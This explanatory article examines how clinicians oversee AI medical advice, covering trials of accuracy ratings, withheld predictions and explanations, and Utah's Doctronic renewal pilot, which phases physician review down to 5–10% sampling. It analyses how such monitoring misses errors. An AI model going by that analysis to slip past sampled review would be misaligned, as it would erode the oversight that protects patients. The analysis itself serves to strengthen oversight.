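| The error is visible | Nobody has recorded the swollen ankles | Explanations of the advice, fuller records |
| The clinician looks for it | The swelling is in a nurse's note that the doctor doesn't open | Accuracy ratings, withheld predictions, recording the clinician's own view |
| The clinician is free to act | The doctor has doubts but needs a consultant's permission to depart from the advice | More authority, more time, protection from blame |
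| The clinician acts before harm occurs | The doctor reviews the order a week after the patient started the higher dose | Review before the prescription goes out |

Because all four must hold, one weak premise limits what review can achieve. Suppose that 60% of errors are visible, that clinicians look for half of those, that they are free to act on 90% of the ones they find, and that they act in time in 90% of those cases:

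60% × 50% × 90% × 90% ≈ 24%

If a better screen got clinicians to look for 90% of the visible errors, they would stop 44% of all errors. Perfect vigilance would stop only 49%, mainly because clinicians can't see the other errors. Recent trials have still focused on vigilance, probably because changing the screen is easier to test than changing hospital records or doctors' working conditions.

### Ratings and traffic lights

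An accuracy rating can show clinicians which recommendations need a careful check. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

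The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial of 44 trained physicians, errors in three of six cases had lowered scores by 11.6 points. A gain of 7.6 points would offset about two-thirds of a loss that size. But the two trials differed in other ways, and a gain at the bottom of the interval would offset only about an eighth.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light probably helped more, since a general accuracy figure doesn't show which of the six recommendations to doubt. The light also gave physicians new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models, so some of the gain may have come from better advice rather than more careful checking.

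Traffic lights could do harm if clinicians stop checking recommendations that get a green light. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that clinicians without the light catch five of them. If clinicians check only the recommendations with a red light, they can catch up to eight errors when the light turns red for eight of the 10, but at most four when it turns red for four, which is fewer than they caught without it. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and Penda's green tick also appeared on many visits with treatment errors.

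### Withholding doubtful predictions

Software could also hide its least certain advice so that clinicians don't follow it when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 physicians in nine US states. Each physician reviewed three cases without AI and then six with it, judging whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing the patient's breathing failure and choosing treatments. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the worst ones.

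| | Accuracy on the conditions where the model was mostly wrong |
|---|---|
| No AI | 66% |
| All predictions shown | 56% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 64% |

Withholding the predictions removed most of the damage, but missed diagnoses rose by 18% and missed treatments by 35% compared with having no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed because the physicians also gave fewer diagnoses and treatments to patients who didn't need them.

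Some physicians may have taken the message as a hint that the condition was unlikely, even though they had passed a check that they understood it. The safety feature could then cause an omission error. For example, a doctor seeing a patient with swollen ankles might skip the heart examination because the program withheld its estimate for heart failure. A message such as "no estimate for heart failure, examine the heart" might work better, but the study didn't test one. Tiredness could also explain some of the missed treatments, because the physicians always did the cases without AI first.

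Jabbour and colleagues also had an advantage that real software lacks, because they already knew the correct diagnoses when they chose by hand which 28 of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. The model was right about only 10% of those 28, compared with 91% of the rest. A working system would have to use the model's uncertainty to decide which predictions to withhold, so it would still display any wrong prediction made with high confidence.

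### Asking for the clinician's view first

A clinician who writes down a plan before seeing the AI's advice can compare the two. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether this order matters. They gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, up to six diagnostic cases and a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other group gave theirs first. In both groups, the software then listed where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

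Physicians scored 85% when the AI's assessment came before their own and 82% when it came after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They scored 75% with conventional resources alone. Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient.

The study included no deliberately wrong advice, so this result is only limited evidence against asking clinicians to answer first. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it more closely usually raised scores. The order that produces the best average with good advice may not be the one that catches the most errors. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12 (8% of the total), so writing down an answer doesn't always stop people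 from abandoning it for a worse one. Goddard's GPs also answered first, and some still changed correct prescriptions after receiving wrong advice.

The physicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it received them beforehand, compared with 3% when it didn't. A second opinion is much less useful if it copies the first, so the software should produce its analysis before it receives the clinician's and keep it hidden until the clinician has answered.

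Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the clinician answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could have been chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant. If the same gaps applied, 30 recommendations a day would take a doctor 29 to 46 minutes longer. That is too much for every renewal of an antacid, but it seems reasonable for a blood thinner or a large dose change. A hospital could also require clinicians to answer first in a small random sample of cases, to measure how often the software changes a correct decision.

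### Explaining the advice

Earlier experiments gave little reason for confidence that showing clinicians the basis for an AI's advice helps them see its errors. Psychiatrists who saw poor antidepressant advice with a list of the features behind it had the lowest scores. A study in the August 2026 issue of Nature Medicine is somewhat more encouraging. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), primary care physicians and members of the public diagnosed skin lesions from images. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model or pictures of similar conditions.

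The physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with the written explanation and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanation. That could help in practice, because a doctor who recognizes that she may be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague.

Explanations made the AI more persuasive to members of the public, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% without one. Explanations seem to help people who know enough to spot flaws in them. A GP may be able to spot a flaw in advice about a common rash but not about an unusual chemotherapy dose, and a patient who is the last to check a prescription often can't.

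An explanation cannot reveal a fact that nobody collected. If the software has no record of the patient's swollen ankles, it can still produce an accurate and convincing explanation of why the blood pressure calls for more amlodipine.

All four studies used written cases or images and concerned diagnosis more than prescribing. They were also too short to show whether clinicians, who often stop responding to drug alerts, would keep responding to a warning light after seeing it thousands of times.

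### Utah's plan to withdraw review

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions without a clinician reviewing every decision. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including amlodipine, and excludes controlled substances. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose.

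The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the software checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for a newer prescription. It then asks about the drug, the condition it treats and whether it is working. It must screen for new side effects, review symptoms related to the drug and the condition, and check allergies, interactions, recent illnesses and any lab tests the drug requires. If the answers suggest a complication or contradict each other, the software refers the case to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also request a referral. *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (Zinsmaster, 2026) gives the price as $4 per renewal.

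If the 70-year-old reports swollen ankles, the patient should be referred, because someone has to examine them and perhaps lower the dose. But a patient who considers swelling normal at 70 may answer "no" to a general question about side effects. A specific question, such as whether shoes or socks have become tight, would probably work better. The chair of Utah's medical board similarly warned that patients may leave out medical history, intentionally or not, according to board minutes published by the State of Utah.

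Some of the relevant facts also have to be measured. A commentator quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but Doctronic's software can't.

Human review decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
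| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | A sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Physicians would still handle referred cases in every phase. Some published accounts of the schedule differ from the signed agreement. The agreement sets the initial review at 250 patients across all drug classes, and Mello's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same figure, but Zinsmaster describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class, which would be a much larger test. The agreement also requires review of all 1,000 cases in phase two, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (2026) reports that the company will sample only 10%.

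### Five months of results

The state released results from the first five months in May. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the referrals. They considered the remaining referrals overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that means roughly:

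| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| Software referred the case | 87 | 193 |

The physicians wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in about 258 cases. The software had referred 193 of these, or 75%, and would have renewed the other 65. The 75% figure is more worrying than the 91%, and more relevant to phase three, when most of those 65 patients would get their tablets without a physician seeing the request.

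The state also reports a higher agreement rate, according to Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two agreed with the software. By that standard, the software missed about 22 cases instead of 65 and caught 90% of those needing more information. But this method could only raise the agreement rate, because second physicians did not check the 655 approvals, and they would probably have objected to some of them.

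The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical board, says that the reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is sensible because two careful doctors often disagree about whether a patient needs another blood test, but agreement doesn't show that a decision is right. The reviewers also judged each case from the history the software had collected. If a patient's swelling never came up in the chat, the physician and the software would agree on a renewal and both be wrong.

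According to Fierce Healthcare, the reviewers are Doctronic's own physicians and the sample is small. The state has since started an independent review, which would be most informative if its reviewers phoned some patients to ask about side effects and assessed the cases without knowing what the software had recommended.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with reviewers as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later phases.

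### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned about the agreement only after the software was in use. It argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, so that a clinician can adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

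The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that the software had to ask about side effects and interactions, and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They added that patients must still see a physician regularly, in person or remotely, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it doesn't meet safety benchmarks.

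This answer is good for phase one but weaker for the later phases, which are the point of the experiment and what the board's argument mainly applies to. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) makes the related objection that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous.

The board also describes how refills should work more than how they usually do. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks every patient about side effects might detect more of them than a doctor who renews without asking. A fair test would compare the software's renewals with ordinary ones. Utah could do this by having the independent reviewers judge both, without telling them which came from the software.

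Faster renewals could help some patients with high blood pressure by keeping them from running out of tablets. But Gerke, Cohen and Parikh point out in the New England Journal of Medicine that faster renewals don't help patients who stopped for other reasons, including side effects, according to Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* (2026). For example, a patient who stopped taking amlodipine because of swollen ankles needs a different prescription.

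The state responded to some of the criticism. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The slides for the board list improved requirements for health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot. These changes address whether errors are visible to reviewers, which reviewers can't improve by being more careful.

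### What 250 reviews can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have occurred yet. If each renewal has a probability *p* of being seriously wrong, the chance of seeing none in 250 is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

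*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. An error rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals, so a phase one with no serious errors would rule out a very dangerous system but not a moderately dangerous one.

This calculation assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, finding no errors is compatible with a true rate twice as high.

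| Share of serious errors that reviewers catch | 95% upper limit after 250 clean reviews |
|---|---|
| All | 1.2% |
| 80% | 1.5% |
| Half | 2.4% |
| 20% | 6.0% |

Nobody knows which row applies to Utah. The organizers could find out by adding deliberately wrong renewals to the reviewers' queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a pharmacy. If reviewers caught 25 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 36% and 64%. Without such a test, a clean record could mean either that the software is safe or that the reviewers are inattentive.

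The number of relevant cases is also smaller than 250. If each patient makes one request and the software recommends renewal for 72% of them, only 180 of the 250 decisions could be wrongly approved renewals. The upper limit then rises to about 1.7%, or 3.3% if reviewers catch half of the errors. Patients who renew several drugs would add cases, but one patient's renewals are not independent of each other.

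With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, there is little more than one patient per drug on average. If ten of them take amlodipine and all ten renewals are fine, the error rate for amlodipine could still be as high as 26%. Reviewing 250 renewals in each drug class would have given a limit of 1.2% for blood-pressure drugs and other heart drugs as a group. This is one reason the difference between the two accounts of the schedule matters.

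Any change to the software also weakens the evidence. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since reviewers considered many referrals overcautious. A less cautious version would send some of the 87 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 straight to the pharmacy, and probably some of the 193 necessary ones too. Reviews of the old version would not show how many, so the count should restart from zero after such a change.

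### Review after the prescription has gone out

If phase two ended with no serious errors found among all 1,250 patients, the upper limit on the serious error rate would fall to about 0.24%, or 0.48% if reviewers catch only half of such errors. But phase two reviews come after the prescription, so the patient may already have taken the tablets. This is often tolerable for a renewal, because the patient has been on the drug for some time and a few more days rarely matter, but not if the patient has just started another drug that interacts dangerously with it.

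In phase three, review mostly stops protecting individual patients. Suppose the software renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, 10 of them seriously wrong, and reviewers catch half the errors they see. With a 10% sample, each error has a 5% chance of detection. The chance of finding at least one in a given month is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With a 5% sample it is about 22%. Over a year the reviewers would probably notice a problem, which makes sampling a reasonable way to monitor the software. But about 95% of affected patients would depend on the software's referral rules, on a pharmacist or on themselves. A larger sample for the riskiest drugs, and for older patients on several drugs, would use the reviewers' time better than a uniform 5% to 10%.

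Sampling finds side effects only if someone asks about them. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal that it learns of, but patients often don't mention symptoms unless prompted. Doctronic could text patients two weeks after each renewal to ask about new symptoms, and forward worrying answers to a physician. This would cost little compared with physician review, and it could catch problems that began after the renewal.

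### From renewals to first prescriptions

Doctronic was still in phase one in August 2026, seven months after the launch. By then, the state had set up a joint working group with the medical board. The state has also dropped two drugs from the pilot's list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

Utah allowed another company, Nolla Health, to go further. On October 5, it began offering acne treatments that its software chooses from photographs of the patient's face and a medical history. These are first prescriptions, so no clinician has previously judged that the drug suits the patient. The pilot covers eight creams and gels for adults with mild to moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, among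 others, and that the company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

Physicians review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, they review prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out, and then they check at least 10% each month. If the first 100 reviews find no serious errors, the upper limit on the rate of such errors is about 3%, or 6% if reviewers catch only half of them. That would be far too high for a blood thinner, but it is easier to accept for a cream whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see and which usually ease when they stop using it.

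The state also changed how it involves doctors. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, so the company's own doctors are not the only check. HealthDay also reports that the state has approved a pilot in which August AI would refill medicines for people with long-term conditions, and that the company needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Requiring this approval is a better safeguard than a patient count alone, if regulators ask how many errors the reviewers would have missed.
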